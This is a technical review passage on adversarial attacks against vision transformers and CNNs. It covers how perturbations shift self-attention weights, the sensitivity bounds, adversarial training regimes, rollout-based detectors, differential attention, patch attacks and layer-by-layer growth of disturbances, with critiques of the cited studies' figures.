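$$s_{ij}=\frac{q_i\cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}},\qquad \alpha_{ij}=\frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_m e^{s_{im}}},\qquad z_i=\sum_j \alpha_{ij}\,v_j$$

The score s compares the query of token i with the key of token j, and d_k is the number of entries in each query. Softmax turns the scores into self-attention weights α, and the output z is the weighted average of the values. The weights for each token i add up to one, so one weight can increase only if others decrease.

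A perturbation of the picture changes the query by Δq and the key by Δk. Their product becomes

$$(q_i+\Delta q_i)\cdot(k_j+\Delta k_j)=q_i\cdot k_j+\Delta q_i\cdot k_j+q_i\cdot\Delta k_j+\Delta q_i\cdot\Delta k_j$$

The two middle terms are linear in the perturbation and the last is quadratic, so doubling the changes to the query and key doubles the middle terms and quadruples the last. Suppose the query and key are single numbers, 2 and 1. Lowering each by 0.1 changes the product by −0.1 − 0.2 + 0.01, and the quadratic term is one thirtieth as large as the other two together. Lowering each by 1 changes the product by −1 − 2 + 1, and the quadratic term is a third as large as the other two together.

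Softmax adds a further bend. Suppose a token has scores of 2 and 0 for two tokens, and an attacker moves each score towards the other:

| Change to each score | New scores | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 and 0 | 0.88 and 0.12 |
| 0.1 | 1.9 and 0.1 | 0.86 and 0.14 |
| 1 | 1 and 1 | 0.50 and 0.50 |
| 2 | 0 and 2 | 0.12 and 0.88 |

Increasing the perturbation from 0.1 to 1 makes the change in the scores ten times larger and the change in the weights about seventeen times larger. Beyond 2, further increases change the weights less and less, because softmax is steepest when two tokens share the weight equally and almost flat when one has nearly all of it. The weights depend only on the difference between the scores, so an attack that raised both scores by 5 would not change them.

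A change in self-attention weights is neither necessary nor sufficient for a wrong label. An attack can also change the output by changing the values while the weights stay the same. If two tokens have the same value, swapping their weights does not change the output.

### No global limit on sensitivity

A function is Lipschitz if its output never changes by more than some fixed number L times the change in its input. If L is known for a whole classifier, one can calculate a perturbation size below which no attack can work. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih proved in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (2021) that standard self-attention has no such L if its tokens can be arbitrarily large.

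A small example shows why. Take three tokens that are single numbers, 0, R and −R, and let each token serve as its own query, key and value. The first token gives every token a weight of one third, so its output is 0. Now raise the first token by a tiny amount δ. Its scores for the other two become δR and −δR, which tilts the weights towards R, and its output rises by about

$$\frac{1+2R^2}{3}\,\delta$$

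For R = 1 the output rises by δ, for R = 10 by 67δ, and for R = 100 by 6,667δ. For any L, a large enough R makes the increase exceed Lδ. The increase grows roughly with R² because R affects both the scores and the values that the weights combine.

A trained classifier has fixed weights and its input pixels have a limited range, so a finite Lipschitz constant L exists, but it may be far too large to be useful. Local bounds are more informative because they cover only the neighbourhood of one picture. Suppose the top class score leads the next by 2, and no nearby perturbation reduces this lead by more than 0.5 per unit of size. The label then can't change for perturbations smaller than 4, provided the 0.5 bound holds up to that size.

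### Training a small transformer at different budgets

The size of the perturbations used in training can determine whether a transformer learns useful self-attention weights at all. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers*, analysed this mathematically for a much simplified ViT. (Benign overfitting means that a model fits noisy training data perfectly and still predicts well on new data.)

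Each artificial image consists of M tokens. One token carries the signal, a fixed vector μ₊ for one class and μ₋ for the other. The two vectors are orthogonal and have the same length ‖μ‖. The other tokens are random noise with standard deviation σ in each entry and contain no information about the class. The model has one self-attention layer followed by a fixed linear layer, and training adjusts only the query, key and value matrices.

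The attacker can move each token by up to τ in ℓ2 norm, so the perturbation across 16 tokens can have a norm of up to 4τ. Training and testing use the same τ, but the results about self-attention weights concern the effect of τ during training, not the effect of larger attacks on an already trained ViT.

Zhang and colleagues distinguish three ranges of τ, where d_h is the number of entries in a query:

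- **Small, up to the order of ‖μ‖ / log d_h.** The model learns to give the signal token more weight, much as it would in standard training. More weight on the signal makes the value matrix fit the signal better, which in turn strengthens the push towards giving it weight.
- **Moderate, from there up to the order of ‖μ‖.** The perturbations cancel the difference between the updates for signal and noise. Every weight stays near its starting value of 1/M, and the model acts like a linear classifier applied to the average token. It can still fit the data, but it needs a stronger signal or more pictures and takes M times as many training steps.
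- **Large, from ‖μ‖ upwards.** Every possible classifier has a robust error of at least 25%.

In the small range, the trained weights also have a local bound. Across all perturbations within the budget, a weight's largest value is at most e/2 (about 1.36) times its smallest, so a weight of 0.7 could rise to at most 0.95.

For the small and moderate ranges, and under further conditions on the amount of data and the signal strength, the share of new pictures that an attack can turn into errors is at most

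$$\exp\!\Big(-C\,d\,\mathrm{SNR}^2\Big(1-\frac{\tau}{\|\mu\|}\Big)^2\Big),\qquad \mathrm{SNR}=\frac{\|\mu\|}{\sigma\sqrt d}$$

Here d is the number of entries per token and C is an unspecified constant. Substituting the definition of SNR turns the exponent into −C(‖μ‖ − τ)²/σ², so the bound depends on how much signal remains after the attacker removes τ of it. If the exponent is −20 without an attack, it is −16.2 when τ is a tenth of ‖μ‖ and −5 when τ is half of ‖μ‖. The larger of these attacks raises the bound from about two in a billion to 0.7%.

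Robust classification must fail before the perturbation reaches size ‖μ‖. The signals of the two classes are vectors of length ‖μ‖ at right angles, so their midpoint is 0.71‖μ‖ from each. A perturbation of that size can make the two signals identical, and no classifier can then have a robust error below 50%. "Up to the order of ‖μ‖" must therefore mean up to some smaller multiple of ‖μ‖, which the theorem does not specify.

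### What the experiments add

Zhang and colleagues varied the perturbation size τ in an experiment with 25 artificial training images of two tokens each and queries of 512 entries. At τ = 0.02‖μ‖, the training loss fell to zero and the self-attention weights concentrated on the signal token. At 0.1‖μ‖, the loss fell to zero more slowly, and the weights stayed nearly uniform while the value matrix grew. At 0.5‖μ‖, the loss did not fall.

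These results match the predicted order, but the formulas don't determine the exact perturbation size at the boundary. With 512 entries, ‖μ‖ / log d_h is about 0.16‖μ‖, yet the weights had already stopped learning at 0.1‖μ‖. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which leaves out constant factors.

Uniform weights are a more likely cause of the failure at 0.5‖μ‖ than the one Zhang and colleagues give. They attribute it to the theorem about large τ, but that theorem applies only when τ is at least ‖μ‖, and it concerns errors on new pictures, not training. Uniform weights let the attacker push both the signal token and the noise token in the harmful direction, and the best linear classifier for this signal fails against such an attack once τ exceeds about 0.35‖μ‖. Self-attention that ignored the noise token would halve the attacker's influence, but at 0.5‖μ‖ the model never learned to ignore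 it.

The researchers also ran experiments on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, a 200-class collection of small photographs. They varied the number of training pictures (N) and the amount of added noise, and accuracy rose with both N and SNR, as predicted. But each experiment held τ fixed as a share of the signal, so they did not test the transition between the ranges. In the tests with a standard ViT-Base, the researchers trained only the query, key and value matrices of the last layer.

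Photographs have no obvious signal strength ‖μ‖, because the part of a cat picture that identifies the cat is not one known vector. In the experiments with small transformers, Zhang and colleagues scaled each whole picture to a length of 5 and used that length as ‖μ‖. Their advice to keep τ below the order of ‖μ‖ / log d_h therefore can't be converted into a perturbation budget such as 4/255 for a real classifier.

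*PatchGuard* (Nafez, Koochakian and colleagues, 2025) did find more widely spread attention weights after adversarial training in a full-sized ViT, but its task was finding anomalies, such as tumours in brain scans, rather than classification. The study measured how many tokens each token draws on in the last layer and sorted the scans into five groups by the result. Groups with more widely spread weights lost less accuracy in locating anomalies under PGD.

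This is a correlation across groups of scans, which may differ in other ways, such as tumour size. Nafez and colleagues' mathematical argument is weak. It gives an upper limit on the perturbation an attacker needs, and raising that limit doesn't show that the attacker needs a larger perturbation. The quantity it relies on is also the same when the weights are perfectly uniform as when every token attends only to itself, although the argument is meant to favour uniform weights.

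### Rollout and detectors in trained classifiers

To compare an original with its attacked version, researchers often merge a ViT's tables of weights by attention rollout. It averages the tables within a layer, mixes in the identity matrix I, and multiplies the results from layer to layer:

$$A_l=\tfrac12 W_l+\tfrac12 I,\qquad \tilde A_l=A_l\,\tilde A_{l-1}$$

Attention rollout averages each layer's matrix of self-attention weights with the identity matrix, to account for each block adding its output to the tokens it received. The equal weighting is a convention, and it dampens changes. Suppose a token gives itself a weight of 0.88 and another token 0.12, and an attack reverses the two. After averaging, the weights go from 0.94 and 0.06 to 0.56 and 0.44, so the token's weight on itself is still the larger one in that layer's rollout, although the actual weights have swapped. Rollout also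 ignores the value vectors, so it can't show whether a change in the weights affected the output.

*ViTGuard* (Sun, Nwodo and colleagues, 2024) uses rollout to detect attacks. It hides a random half of the image's patches, reconstructs them with a second network trained on clean images, and gives both the received and the reconstructed image to the classifier. One detector measures how much the classification token's rollout weights differ between the two images, and another compares the token's internal representation. Reconstruction changes a clean image little but removes part of an adversarial perturbation, so a large difference suggests an attack.

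The table gives the area under the curve (AUC) for a ViT-Base with 16-pixel patches. AUC is the chance that a detector scores a random adversarial image higher than a random normal one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The ℓ∞ budget for PGD was 0.03 on CIFAR-10 and 0.06 on Tiny ImageNet, about 8 and 15 grey levels. Patch-Fool, an attack that targets self-attention, changed four patches.

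| Attack and data | AUC from rollout weights | AUC from the classification token |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, CIFAR-10 | 0.996 | 0.984 |
| Carlini–Wagner, CIFAR-10 | 0.922 | 0.991 |
| PGD, Tiny ImageNet | 0.995 | 1.000 |
| Carlini–Wagner, Tiny ImageNet | 0.942 | 0.989 |
| Patch-Fool, Tiny ImageNet | 0.994 | 0.780 |

Rollout does worst on the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for small perturbations. On CIFAR-10, these perturbations had an average ℓ2 length of 1.37. That is about 0.9 grey levels per colour value if it was measured on the enlarged 224 by 224 pixel images with values from 0 to 1. Rollout may do worse here because smaller perturbations disturb the attention weights less, but the attacks also differ in how far they push the image past the decision boundary, which could also explain the result.

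Switching the classifier to CaiT, a ViT variant that adds the classification token only in its last layers, also weakened the rollout signal. Rollout gave an AUC of 0.79 for PGD, while the classification token still gave 0.9996. An attack can evidently succeed on a ViT without clearly changing its rollout weights.

Sun and colleagues also tested an attacker who knew about the detectors. They added terms to the Carlini–Wagner attack to keep the rollout weights and the classification token close to those of the repaired picture. Without detection, this attack fooled the classifier on 55.8% of pictures from CIFAR-100 (a 100-class relative of CIFAR-10) and 42.4% of pictures from Tiny ImageNet. With both detectors, set to reject 1% of normal pictures, these rates fell to 24.3% and 11.6%. When the detectors were set to reject 5%, the rates fell to 6.7% and 5.6%.

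Almost half of the successful CIFAR-100 attacks evade detection at the stricter setting, so Sun and colleagues overstate their result when they conclude that adaptive attacks fail. The ordinary Carlini–Wagner attack reduced the classifier's accuracy on CIFAR-100 to 0%, so avoiding detection made the adaptive version much less effective. Sun and colleagues also say that randomly choosing which patches to hide makes attacks harder, but an attacker might overcome this by averaging over many random choices.

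*PROTEGO* (Wu, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector that is often mentioned alongside this one but does not use self-attention weights. It trains a single linear layer to tell normal images from attacked ones using the transformer's output features. For a ViT-Base with 16-pixel patches, its AUC was 0.998 for PGD and 0.979 for Carlini–Wagner. Wu and colleagues claim in the abstract that the AUC is above 0.95 for all six attacks, but their results for the version with 32-pixel patches include 0.925 and 0.931. They also say the detector withstands adaptive attacks, but report no test against one.

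On a normal picture of an eagle, the rollout map highlights the head and beak. On attacked pictures, a version of rollout that also uses gradients highlights the edges of the image instead. These are examples judged by eye, and the gradients make this version partly a saliency map.

Wu and colleagues measured attack success at six budgets from 1/256 to 32/256, but not how the self-attention weights changed between budgets. Sun and colleagues used one ℓ∞ budget for each data set. The detector results therefore show that attacks often leave traces inside a ViT, but not how large a perturbation must be to leave one or how the trace grows with perturbation size. The sizes of the PROTEGO perturbations are also uncertain, because Wu and colleagues list an ℓ∞ size of 2.06 and an ℓ2 size of 0.58 for PGD on one model, and a perturbation's ℓ2 norm cannot be smaller than its ℓ∞ norm on the same scale.

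### Differential attention

Some newer transformers compute two tables of self-attention weights and subtract one from the other. This design, called differential attention, aims to remove background that both tables pick up:

$$A_{\mathrm{DA}}=A_1-\lambda A_2$$

The number λ usually starts at 0.8 and changes during training. Takahashi, Yamabe and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness*, examined whether this cancellation also removes adversarial perturbations. For very small perturbations, they compare the sensitivity of the combined table with that of the first table alone:

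$$\frac{\|\nabla A_{\mathrm{DA}}\|}{\|\nabla A_1\|}=\sqrt{1+\lambda^2\rho^2-2\lambda\rho\cos\theta}$$

Here ρ is the length of the second table's gradient divided by that of the first, and θ is the angle between the gradients. With λ = 0.8 and gradients of equal length, the ratio is 0.2 if they point the same way, 1.28 at a right angle and 1.8 if they point in opposite directions. Subtraction can therefore cancel most of a perturbation's effect or nearly double it. Takahashi and colleagues often found opposed gradients in trained networks, and argue that the design makes them more likely.

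They also estimated local Lipschitz constants and found higher values with differential attention than with standard attention. They used random perturbations of up to 8/255, which can easily miss the most harmful direction, so the true values may be higher. The formula holds only for vanishingly small perturbations.

In single-layer networks on CIFAR-10, attacks succeeded more often against differential attention. With a perturbation budget of 1/255, the success rate was 41% when λ started at 0.5, 85% at 0.8 and 42% at 0.95. The formula alone doesn't predict the drop at 0.95. Networks with different starting values also learn different weights, so their gradients may differ in length and direction.

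Takahashi and colleagues argue that stacking layers gives differential attention an advantage against small perturbations, because each layer cancels some of what the last one let through, and that larger budgets erase this advantage. On CIFAR-10, attacks at 1/255 did succeed less often as they added layers. They report the same trend on Tiny ImageNet, but their own numbers for four-layer networks don't show it:

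| Budget | Attack success, standard attention | Attack success, differential attention |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5/255 | 18.7% | 23.6% |
| 1/255 | 23.1% | 28.2% |
| 2/255 | 38.6% | 38.7% |
| 4/255 | 64.9% | 63.2% |

Differential attention is worse at the two smallest perturbation budgets and about equal at the larger ones. The theory offered to explain the advantage also has a gap. According to the theory, two average per-layer factors, each raised to the power of the number of layers, become equal at some depth. But two different positive numbers raised to the same power are never equal, so a crossover is possible only if the averages change with depth.

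The effect of adversarial training also depended on the perturbation size used in training. Training at 0.25/255 reduced attack success at that size from 33% to 25%, but success at 1/255 rose from 85% to 88%. Training at 1/255 reduced attack success at 1/255 to 43%, but accuracy on clean images fell from 87% to 74%.

### Patches that gain or lose weight

For patch attacks, size usually means area. Gu, Tresp and Qin (2021), in *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?*, compared ordinary damage such as noise and blur with adversarial changes confined to patches. They trained a ResNet-50 with the same recipe as DeiT-small, a ViT of similar size and accuracy. Each picture had 196 patches, so one patch is 0.5% of the area. The table shows the share of correctly classified pictures that became errors:

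| Change to the picture | DeiT-small | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| 32 patches, natural damage | 1.8% | 3.7% |
| 96 patches, natural damage | 7.4% | 18.2% |
| All 196 patches, natural damage | 38.9% | 49.8% |
| 1 patch, adversarial | 61.5% | 30.6% |
| 2 patches, adversarial | 95.4% | 59.3% |
| 4 patches, adversarial | 100% | 87.2% |

Rollout maps suggest why the ViT responded in opposite ways to natural damage and adversarial patches. When natural damage covered the main object, the maps showed less weight on the damaged patches, and when it fell on the background, most weight stayed on the object. An adversarial patch instead drew weight to itself. The attacker can shape the patch so that its key matches the queries of many other tokens, and softmax then reduces the weight on everything else.

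How far the weights move is less clear. Gu and colleagues say that the weight on an attacked patch comes close to 1, but they measured input gradients, which form a saliency map. For DeiT-small, an adversarial patch of 16 by 16 pixels held 2.0% of the total gradient for the true class, about four times its share of the area. A patch of 32 by 32 pixels held 5.3%, or 2.6 times its share. For ResNet-50, the figures were 0.4% and 1.4%. DeiT-small's gradient was therefore somewhat concentrated on the patch, but most of it lay elsewhere.

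The size of a patch attack depends on how much each pixel can change as well as on the patch's area. On DeiT-tiny, a smaller version of DeiT, one patch with no limit on pixel changes caused errors on 63.3% of pictures. When each pixel could change by at most about 8 grey levels, the rate was 11.2%.

The effect of an adversarial patch also depends on its alignment with the grid of input patches. When Gu and colleagues moved a finished adversarial patch on DeiT-tiny sideways by 16 pixels, so that it exactly covered the neighbouring input patch, it still fooled the network on 29% of pictures. When they moved it by only one pixel, it fooled the network on 2.5%. The one-pixel shift splits the pattern between two tokens, so neither has the key that the attacker computed.

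To test whether self-attention causes the weakness, Gu and colleagues divided all attention scores by a temperature T greater than 1 before the softmax. If an adversarial patch scores 10 and the other 196 tokens score 0, the patch gets 99% of the weight at T = 1 but only 43% at T = 2. This smoothing made DeiT more robust to adversarial patches with little loss of accuracy on clean images.

Other designs support the same conclusion. Swin, which restricts self-attention to local windows, was about as robust to adversarial patches as the CNNs, and smoothing hardly helped it. MLP-Mixer splits images into patches like a ViT but has no self-attention, and one adversarial patch fooled it on 31% of images, close to the rate for the ResNet-50. Splitting images into patches is evidently not enough to cause the weakness, though Swin and MLP-Mixer differ from DeiT in more than their self-attention.

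## How the disturbance changes from layer to layer

Researchers can compare the internal representations of a clean picture and its attacked version at every layer of a CNN or a ViT, whereas self-attention weights exist only in transformers. They usually find that the difference between the representations starts small and grows with depth. How large the difference looks depends on how it is measured, and few studies have tested more than one perturbation size.

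### Three measures and what they ignore

Let z be a layer's activation vector for the clean picture and z′ the vector for the attacked one. Two common measures compare them directly:

$$\text{relative distance}=\frac{\|z'-z\|_2}{\|z\|_2},\qquad \text{cosine similarity}=\frac{z\cdot z'}{\|z\|_2\,\|z'\|_2}$$

Cosine similarity depends only on the angle between the vectors, so it ignores changes in length. Relative distance includes length, but does not distinguish a vector that turned from one that only grew.

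Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares two representations of a whole set of pictures. Each representation is a matrix, R or R′, with one row per picture and one column per unit, after subtracting each column's average:

$$\mathrm{CKA}(R,R')=\frac{\|R'^{\top}R\|_F^2}{\|R^{\top}R\|_F\,\|R'^{\top}R'\|_F}$$

The norm ‖·‖_F is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. CKA is close to 1 when pictures that are near each other in one representation are also near each other in the other.

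Suppose a layer has two units and gives the clean picture the activations (3, 4).

| Activations after the attack | Relative distance | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| (6, 8) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| (4, 3) | 0.28 | 0.96 |
| (−4, 3) | 1.41 | 0.00 |

An attack could double a layer's activation vector, swap its entries or rotate it by 90 degrees. If it made the same change for every image in the set, the CKA between the clean and attacked activations would be 1, because CKA ignores overall scale, reflection and rotation. But the next layer's weights are fixed, so a rotation could still change every label.

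CKA can also be high when two layers encode different features, as *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training* (2026) points out. Layers of a ViT may resemble one another partly because each block adds its output to the tokens it received. *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?* (Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues, 2021) found high CKA between the lower and higher layers of ViTs and much lower values in ResNets. But *Internal Representations of Vision Models Through the Lens of Frames* (2022) used a variant of CKA based on altered copies of pictures and found greater differences between ViT layers.

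### Why an adversarial change outgrows random noise

For a small perturbation δ, each layer acts almost like a matrix. *On Generation of Adversarial Examples using Convex Programming* (2018) uses this approximation to follow the change through a network:

$$\Delta z_L \approx J_L\,J_{L-1}\cdots J_1\,\delta$$

The entries of the Jacobian J_l are the rates at which the outputs of layer l change with its inputs. A layer's gain is the factor by which it multiplies the length of the disturbance. If each of 12 layers has a gain of 1.3, the disturbance becomes about 23 times as long (1.3¹² ≈ 23).

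How much a layer enlarges or shrinks a change depends on the direction of the change. Suppose every layer has 100 entries, triples changes in one direction and halves changes in the other 99. An attacker puts the whole perturbation in the tripled direction. Random noise of the same length has, on average, only a hundredth of its squared length in that direction.

| Length of the change | At the input | After 1 layer | After 2 layers | After 3 layers |
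|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 1 | 3 | 9 | 27 |
| Random | 1 | 0.58 | 0.93 | 2.70 |

The noise shrinks at first, then grows once its small part in the tripled direction dominates. The ratio between the two lengths approaches 10, which is √d for d = 100, the same factor Fawzi and colleagues derived for linear classifiers. Real layers do not all stretch the same direction, so an attack has to find an input direction that the layers combined stretch a lot.

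*Residual Networks as Nonlinear Systems* (2019) compared how FGSM perturbations and random noise of the same size change as they pass through a trained residual network, using ten CIFAR-10 pictures. The adversarial change grew faster. In the network's third stage, the random change shrank while the adversarial one rose sharply towards the end.

The approximation works best for small perturbations. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial Examples* (2017) found that class scores followed it closely at small ε. A larger perturbation switches more ReLU units on or off, which changes the matrices, so doubling the perturbation no longer doubles the change in later layers.

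### A sweep through the layers of a CNN

Researchers including Liao and colleagues (2018) and Xie and colleagues (2019) described this growth in CNNs before vision transformers existed. The most useful numbers on perturbation size come from Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks with Neuron Sensitivity*. They used PGD to attack VGG-16, a CNN with 13 convolutional layers, on CIFAR-10 at budgets from 1 to 8 grey levels. They measured the disturbance as a relative ℓ1 distance, computed separately for each feature map. The adversarially trained network had a training budget of 8.

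| Network and layer | Budget 1 | Budget 2 | Budget 4 | Budget 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, 10th convolution | 0.47 | 0.72 | 0.96 | 1.18 |
| Standard, 13th convolution | 1.08 | 1.48 | 1.75 | 1.88 |
| Adversarially trained, 10th convolution | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.42 |
| Adversarially trained, 13th convolution | 0.11 | 0.23 | 0.42 | 0.66 |

In the standard network, an eightfold increase in the budget multiplied the change in the last convolution by only 1.7. Most of the damage had happened by a budget of 2, which cut accuracy from 91.1% to 20.6%. In the adversarially trained network, the change was far smaller and grew sixfold over the same increase, which is much closer to proportional. Its accuracy was 72.2% at a budget of 2 and 37.2% at 8.

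The disturbance grew by a smaller factor between layers under the larger attack. In the standard network, the relative change grew by a factor of 2.3 from the 10th to the 13th convolution at a budget of 1, but by a factor of 1.6 at a budget of 8. A large perturbation has less room to grow because it has already changed much of the representation by the 10th convolution.

The disturbance doesn't always grow with depth. In the adversarially trained network, it fell between the 12th and 13th convolutions at every budget, for example from 0.89 to 0.66 at a budget of 8. The ratio also depends on where it is measured. Just after the ReLU units that follow the standard network's 12th convolution, it was 5.4 at a budget of 1, 20.6 at 2 and 18.3 at 3. It probably became erratic there because ReLU sets many activations to zero, which can bring the ratio's denominator close to zero.

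Zhang and colleagues also attacked the network using ten different wrong labels as targets. The most sensitive feature maps in the lower layers were largely the same for every target, but those in the higher layers differed. This fits the usual view of CNNs, in which lower layers respond to edges and textures that many classes share.

In other CNN studies, the largest differences also appear in the late layers. *Exploring Layerwise Adversarial Robustness Through the Lens of t-SNE* (2024) cites work by Cianfarani and colleagues in which clean and attacked representations were similar in early layers but had almost no similarity at the last layer of undefended networks. In *Extreme Value Preserving Networks* (2020), the relative distance rose sharply at the end of ordinary networks.

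### Steady growth or a few jumps

Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Few Large Shifts* that most of the disturbance's growth happens at a few layers. For four CNN designs on three data sets, they measured the average squared change per entry in each layer and divided it by the value for the layer before. At least one of these growth factors exceeded a limit set using harmless changes in 87.5% of attacked images, compared with 3.6% of images that were cropped, flipped or given random noise. On average, the largest factor made up 70% of the sum of all factors.

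That 70% overstates how concentrated the growth is, because growth factors multiply. If five layers each have a factor of 2 and a sixth has a factor of 20, the sixth accounts for two thirds of the sum of the factors. But the other five together multiply the change by 32, more than the sixth does.

The comparison with harmless changes has a similar problem. Flipping a picture usually alters its pixel values far more than an attack does, and a change that starts large has less room to grow. Some of the gap between 87.5% and 3.6% may therefore come from the size of the change rather than its adversarial direction. A fairer test would compare changes that are the same size at the input.

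Yun and colleagues built a detector on this idea, but an attacker who knows about the detector can often evade it. With the detector set to reject 5% of normal pictures, attacks at 8/255 both fooled the classifier and escaped detection on 77% to 79% of the pictures the classifier had originally classified correctly.

### Inside a vision transformer

In *Mechanistic Understandings of Representation Vulnerabilities and Engineering Robust Vision Transformers*, Islam, Chacko and colleagues (2025) followed attacks through the 12 layers of a ViT-Base. They took five pictures from each of 100 ImageNet classes and gave each a randomly chosen target picture from another class. The attack altered each original until its final classification token resembled the target's, producing 500 pairs of clean and attacked pictures.

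The researchers measured the cosine similarity of the classification token within each pair. With the layers numbered from 0 to 11, they found three phases:

- **Layers 0 to 2:** The clean and attacked tokens were very similar.
- **Layers 3 to 8:** They gradually diverged.
- **Layers 9 to 11:** Their similarity dropped sharply, while similarity to the target picture's token rose.

The patch tokens changed in a similar way. In layers 0 to 2, between 80% and 100% of them had a similarity above 0.8. In the middle layers, the outputs of the feed-forward blocks diverged most, and in the last layers the outputs of the self-attention blocks also changed considerably. After each block's output was added to the tokens, the tokens stayed more similar than the outputs themselves.

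That last result could arise because each block adds its output to the token it receives. Suppose a token is (10, 0) and a block adds (0, 2) for the clean picture but (0, −2) for the attacked one. The block's two outputs point in opposite directions, but the sums, (10, 2) and (10, −2), have a cosine similarity of 0.92.

Islam and colleagues also ranked units by multiplying each activation by its gradient. They called a unit adversarial if it was among the most important for the attacked picture but not for the clean one. When they counted the top 2% of units as important, the share of adversarial units peaked at 60% to 70% in the late layers, then fell sharply at the end. The share rose earlier in the feed-forward blocks than in the self-attention blocks.

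It is unclear what total these percentages are based on. They cannot mean that 60% of the units were adversarial for a single patch, since only 2% of units counted as important for that patch. If each patch has its own top 2%, the combined list for all patches could include most of a layer's units. The ranking may also depend on the predicted class, as saliency maps do. If so, a change in the predicted class would change the list even if the activations barely changed.

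### How much the attack determines the result

The sharp late drop results partly from the attack's goal, which was a cosine similarity of 0.97 between the final classification tokens of the attacked and target pictures. If the original and target have different final tokens, a successful attack must move the token away from the original's by the last layer. An ordinary PGD attack only has to raise the loss, and might spread its effect differently across the layers.

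In the early layers, the classification token is similar for clean and perturbed images partly because it starts as the same learned vector for every image. It can differ only after it draws information from the patches. The patch tokens are better evidence that the disturbance starts small, since they depend on the image from the beginning.

The perturbations may also have been large. The attack stopped when it had reached the desired similarity with an ℓ2 distance of at most 36, or after 2,000 steps. Islam and colleagues do not state the pixel scale, which makes an enormous difference:

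| Scale of the pixel values | ℓ2 distance of 36, spread evenly |
|---|---|
| 0 to 255 | 0.09 grey levels per entry |
| Normalised, with a standard deviation of about 0.225 | 5 grey levels per entry |
| 0 to 1 | 24 grey levels per entry |

An image file could not store a change of 0.09 grey levels. A change of 5 would be slightly above the usual ImageNet budget of 4/255, and 24 would be six times that budget. The experiment used only one stopping rule, so it can't show whether a smaller perturbation would diverge at a later layer or diverge less.

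A second experiment gives more direct evidence that the early changes matter. Weakening the units that the researchers had identified as adversarial raised ViT-Base's accuracy from 0% to 71.6% against their own attack, and from 11.7% to 71.3% against 100-step PGD. Weakening units in layer 0 was enough to restore high accuracy, but weakening them only in the last few layers left accuracy near zero.

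This suggests that small changes in early layers lead to the large changes in later ones, but almost any alteration to the network might disrupt a perturbation computed for the original version. Altering the same number of randomly chosen units would help separate these explanations. Islam and colleagues also don't report any attack designed for the altered network, so the restored accuracy doesn't establish that the defence is robust.

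### Perturbation size in vision transformers

Lemarchant, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Inference Time Evidences of Adversarial Attacks for Forensic on Transformers*, tested six ℓ∞ budgets on 10,000 ImageNet images. They used CKA to measure the similarity between a network's layers and how it changed under attack. In ViT-S/16, a small ViT, the feed-forward outputs around the seventh block changed at every perturbation size, and the change spread to neighbouring blocks as the perturbation grew. The self-attention outputs changed very little, although some heads attended to nearer or more distant patches.

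The table includes the smallest and largest budgets. Overlap compares the distributions of CKA results for clean and attacked pictures in the layers that reacted most, and 1 means they are identical.

| Attack | Budget in grey levels | Accuracy of ViT-S/16 | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0.26 | 51.4% | 0.99 |
| PGD | 2.6 | 6.5% | 0.99 |
| FGSM | 7.9 | 8.9% | 0.97 |
| FGSM | 15.8 | 10.6% | 0.93 |

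The internal pattern followed the size of the perturbation more closely than the number of errors it caused. PGD at 2.6 grey levels caused the most errors but barely changed this measure, while FGSM at 15.8 caused fewer errors and changed it more noticeably.

However, the measure may have missed much of the disturbance. Lemarchant and colleagues computed CKA on batches of only four pictures. Very small batches tend to give high values whatever the layers contain, and with two pictures CKA is always 1. The researchers also compared the attacked layers with one another, so an attack that changed two layers in matching ways would not show up in the comparison.

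The smaller budgets used PGD and the larger ones FGSM, so the attacks differ in method as well as size. The PGD step was 0.025 on a scale from 0 to 1, more than twice the largest PGD budget. Each step therefore either moved a pixel value from one end of its permitted range to the other or left it where it was, which is a poor way to search for the best perturbation.

How the disturbance depends on perturbation size is reasonably clear for one small CNN but only roughly known for vision transformers. No 2025 or 2026 study appears to have measured relative distance or cosine similarity in every layer of a ViT under a strong attack at several perturbation budgets. Those measurements would show whether the layer at which the representations diverge depends on the perturbation's size.

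### Fine-tuning on blur and noise

Gao, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers*, studied how fine-tuning changes a ViT-Base internally. Despite the title, they used Gaussian blur and random noise rather than worst-case perturbations. They fine-tuned separate copies of the network on 10,000 images, using three strengths of blur and three of noise.

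After training with the strongest blur, accuracy on new blurred pictures rose from 64.9% to 75.3%. The improvement did not extend to noisy pictures, and training on noise did not help with blur. It would be risky to assume that any of these networks could resist an attack.

The researchers fed the classification token from each layer into the final classifier to see at which layer the correct class became the top prediction. After fine-tuning, this happened at an earlier layer on average, especially for blurred pictures. However, the final classifier normally receives only the last layer's token, so its predictions from earlier layers may not reflect everything those layers contain.

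Sparse autoencoders were trained to rewrite activations as a much longer list with only a few active entries, in the hope that each entry corresponds to a recognisable feature. The cosine similarities between the lists for clean and blurred versions of the same patches had almost the same distribution before and after fine-tuning with the strongest blur.

Gao and colleagues infer from the similar distributions that robustness may not depend on fundamentally different representations. But the distributions show only that blur disturbed the two sets of features by similar amounts. The features could still differ, and the autoencoders covered only the second-to-last layer.

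### Representations of robust networks

Adversarial training reduces the disturbance inside a network, as the VGG-16 measurements show. *Rethinking Robust Contrastive Learning from the Adversarial Perspective* (2023) likewise found that clean and attacked pictures had similar representations in adversarially trained networks but not in standard ones. This was true whether or not the networks were trained with labels.

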